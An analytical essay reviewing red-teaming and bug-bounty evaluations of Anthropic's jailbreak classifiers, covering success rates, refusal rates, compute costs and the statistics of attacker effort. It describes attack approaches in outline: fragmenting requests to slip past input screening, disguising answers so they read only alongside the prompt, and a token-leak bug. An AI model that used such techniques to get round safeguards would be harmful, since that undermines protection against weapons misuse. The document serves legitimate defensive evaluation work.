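Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model, though nine answered more than six at that level. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. Many of the best reports scored well partly because the grading tended to reward very long answers, even when much of the content was general.

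One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The team didn't count it because the classifier had worked, but a real attacker could still have exploited the bug.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is the main problem with this result. No company could sell a product that refused so often, so the test shows only that a very strict screen is hard to beat.

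Sharma and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of the input classifier. They took a random tenth of the prompts from the programme and ran them with different parts of the defence switched on:

| Defence | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model with no refusal training | 16% |
| Claude's refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

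The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the prompts that would have worked on Claude, and the remaining 2% directly measures how often the classifier and Claude failed on the same prompt. However, this figure comes from the prototype, which had a very high refusal rate. The participants also wrote their prompts to beat both the input and output classifiers. An attacker who faced only the input classifier wouldn't have needed to disguise the answer, and could probably have done better than 2%.

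### A version that people could use

The team then trained smaller classifiers on more examples of harmless content and tested them on automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The attempts used techniques the team had kept out of the classifiers' training. Claude refused 14% of the attempts by itself and over 95% with the classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

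Anthropic says the rise in refusals wasn't statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on chemists and chemistry students.

In these tests, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Someone picking attempts from the collection at random would need about 23 tries to get an answer, instead of one or two. But the researchers prepared the collection in advance. They designed some of the attempts to get past classifiers, but nobody searched for new ones against the finished system. The researchers also set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible from the dataset that included the held-out attempts. This probably inflates the result only slightly, because adjusting two thresholds leaves little room to fit the data.

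These methods also reduced refusals in the original setting. Improved classifiers for the prototype's full range of weapons topics refused about 1.74% of production traffic and still beat the prototype on the replayed prompts. The participants had never attacked this version, so the comparison favours it.

### Five days in public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart in its account of the test shows 339 people passing the first question, so the total may leave out people who didn't pass it.

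Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants (one of them a team of two) passed them on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the attack for some of the other questions. Anthropic had added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

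The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions in it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In normal use, it could have watched for accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and updated them, although the winning jailbreaks would still have worked until the update.

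The 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed, so they don't measure how long it took to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say how long the winning team worked, and it could have been 20 hours or 200.

### From judging inputs to judging whole exchanges

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found a weakness in the original design that a better input classifier might not have fixed. Its two classifiers worked separately, so neither assessed the prompt and the answer together. Attackers could break up a harmful request so that the input classifier missed it, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt.

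The researchers replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then the response as the model writes it. A request that looks harmless at first often becomes recognisable as harmful once the model starts answering. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well when given both sides of the conversation.

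Anthropic's strongest systems no longer screen only inputs. They can still block a prompt before the model answers, but much of their advantage comes from screening the answer too, so their results probably overstate what input screening alone would achieve.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious find if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

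| System | Guarded model | Serious finds | Attempts | Finds per million attempts | Live traffic refused | Classifier compute (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers, with the smaller one checking first | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
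| Probe first, then probe and exchange classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the drop in computing needed. The last system uses a probe to check all traffic and sends only about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier, so it needs about a fortieth as much computing as the second system. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% in computing if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

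The company also reports that refusals fell 87% compared with the original classifiers, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about 32% when measured against the version of the old design that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for their own comparison, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it.

### Can anyone tell the four systems apart?

The data gives almost no reason to think the fourth system in the table is harder to break than the third. Finds per attempt fall steadily down the table, but the counts are tiny. The third system had five finds in 569,000 attempts, and the fourth had one in 198,000. The fourth system received 26% of the two systems' combined attempts, so if they were equally hard to break, each of the six finds would have had about a 26% chance of being on the fourth. It would then have had one find or none about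 half the time.

Other comparisons are only a little stronger. If the first two systems were equally hard to break, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. For the first and fourth systems, the figure is about 15%. The three newer systems together had eight finds in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. A difference at least this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the new designs as a group are probably harder to break.

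Even this calculation treats every attempt as independent, although one person may send thousands of variations of the same idea. Between the second and third systems, the company also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced half the questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and paid less for attacks that worked on only some of the questions. Some of these changes should have helped people find serious weaknesses, but the lower payment for partial attacks may have discouraged people from reporting them.

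The guarded model changed too. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this accounts for much of the difference between the first two systems, because earlier results suggested that the classifiers mattered more than the model they guarded.

Attacks that get the model to answer every question are the most worrying, and these are even rarer. On the first system, participants found four that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none on the last two systems.

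According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and the help of automated tools. Bounty hunters had found none in nearly 570,000 attempts. The fourth system received about a third as many attempts, so the bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak there is weak evidence that none exists.

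The paper also reports that the fourth system's only serious find took 30 hours, longer than the quickest find on any other system. This comparison favours whichever system has the fewest finds, because the shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time even if both systems are equally hard to break. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that these times depend heavily on how much testing each system received, so they rely mainly on the rate per attempt.

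### How much ability a disguise costs

The two disguises cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. These drops are larger than they look, because each question has four choices and guessing would score about 25%. The first disguise left the model with roughly half of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with only about 15%.

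These losses apply only to the two disguises tested, both aimed at the older classifiers. Someone seeking advice on a weapon will use whichever working disguise harms the answers least, so the smaller loss is a better guide to how much quality an attacker gives up. Multiple-choice questions may also be a poor substitute for a long set of instructions, where one wrong detail can ruin the result.

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to show why incomplete help might matter so much. They assumed that an attacker working on a project with many steps had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, because their most successful participant had gotten answers to six of ten questions. The chance of getting detailed answers for ten steps in a row is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

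The researchers present this as an illustration, and it probably makes the protection look stronger than it is. An attacker who gets a poor answer can ask again, look elsewhere or work out the missing part. The steps also aren't equally well protected. In the bounty programme, only four reports answered the hardest question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, while more than 30 answered the easiest. A screen that reliably blocks one essential step could stop a novice completely even if it fails on all the others, but one that blocks only steps that are easy to look up would barely hinder an attacker.

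### From ten minutes to seven hours

Government testers also needed much more effort to find a universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, mentioned earlier, as a fortyfold increase in expert effort. The testers still found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined.

The comparison covers two unnamed systems from 2024 and 2025 and one subject, biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended. The institute says protection varies greatly between companies and types of request, so an operator can't assume that its own safeguards improved at the same rate. The testers recorded whether a model complied with harmful requests but didn't check whether its answers were correct or whether a novice could use them.

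These figures don't show how much of the increase came from input screening. The second system might have had better refusal training, an output classifier, closer monitoring, or a different model. The closest thing to a breakdown is the replay test on Anthropic's prototype, where the input classifier provided most of the protection. But that test measured success on old prompts, and a screen that blocks 86% of them might add an hour or a month to the search for a new one.

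Still, a fortyfold increase is far larger than the 70% that monitoring added to the attack on CIFAR-10. Both figures come from attackers who dealt with the defence in place. Modern safeguards can evidently take a skilled person most of a working day to get past, at least in a well-defended area. Someone planning a project that will take months can spare that time, though it is a lot for someone who is merely curious.

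### What hours of red-teaming measure

A bounty programme can total many hours even if each participant spends little time. The 183 active participants in the prototype's programme spent 4,720 hours, an average of 26 each, whereas the universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took one person about 100 hours. Some participants no doubt worked much longer than average, but many people who each try for a few days may never find an attack that needs a month of steady work.

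When testers find no universal jailbreak, the hours they spent set only a loose lower limit on how long it takes to find one. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours on the final system. If every hour were equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, and one turned up every 580 hours on average, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in that time. For the prototype's 4,720 hours, the same 5% chance corresponds to one about every 1,600 hours. Hours aren't interchangeable, though, and a specialist with automated tools may get much more done in each one than a newcomer.

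Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from logs of when participants sent messages, then adjusted the estimates using participants' own reports. They warn that participants may have exaggerated.

The attacks people look for also depend on what counts as success. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by Anthropic's focus on a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Such a gap matters most when one answer is enough to do harm. The prototype's participants were also paid once an answer reached half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer, so they had little reason to improve an attack further.

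Red-teamers don't face quite the same obstacles as real attackers. They get feedback on their answers and don't have to worry about the police, which makes their work faster. But they have a deadline and a fixed reward, while a strongly motivated attacker may keep going after a red-teamer would have stopped.

The measured difficulty of an attack can also fall without any change to the defence. In 2019, the best attack on Chen and colleagues' monitoring system used up 97 accounts. Four years later, comparable attacks needed about 20.
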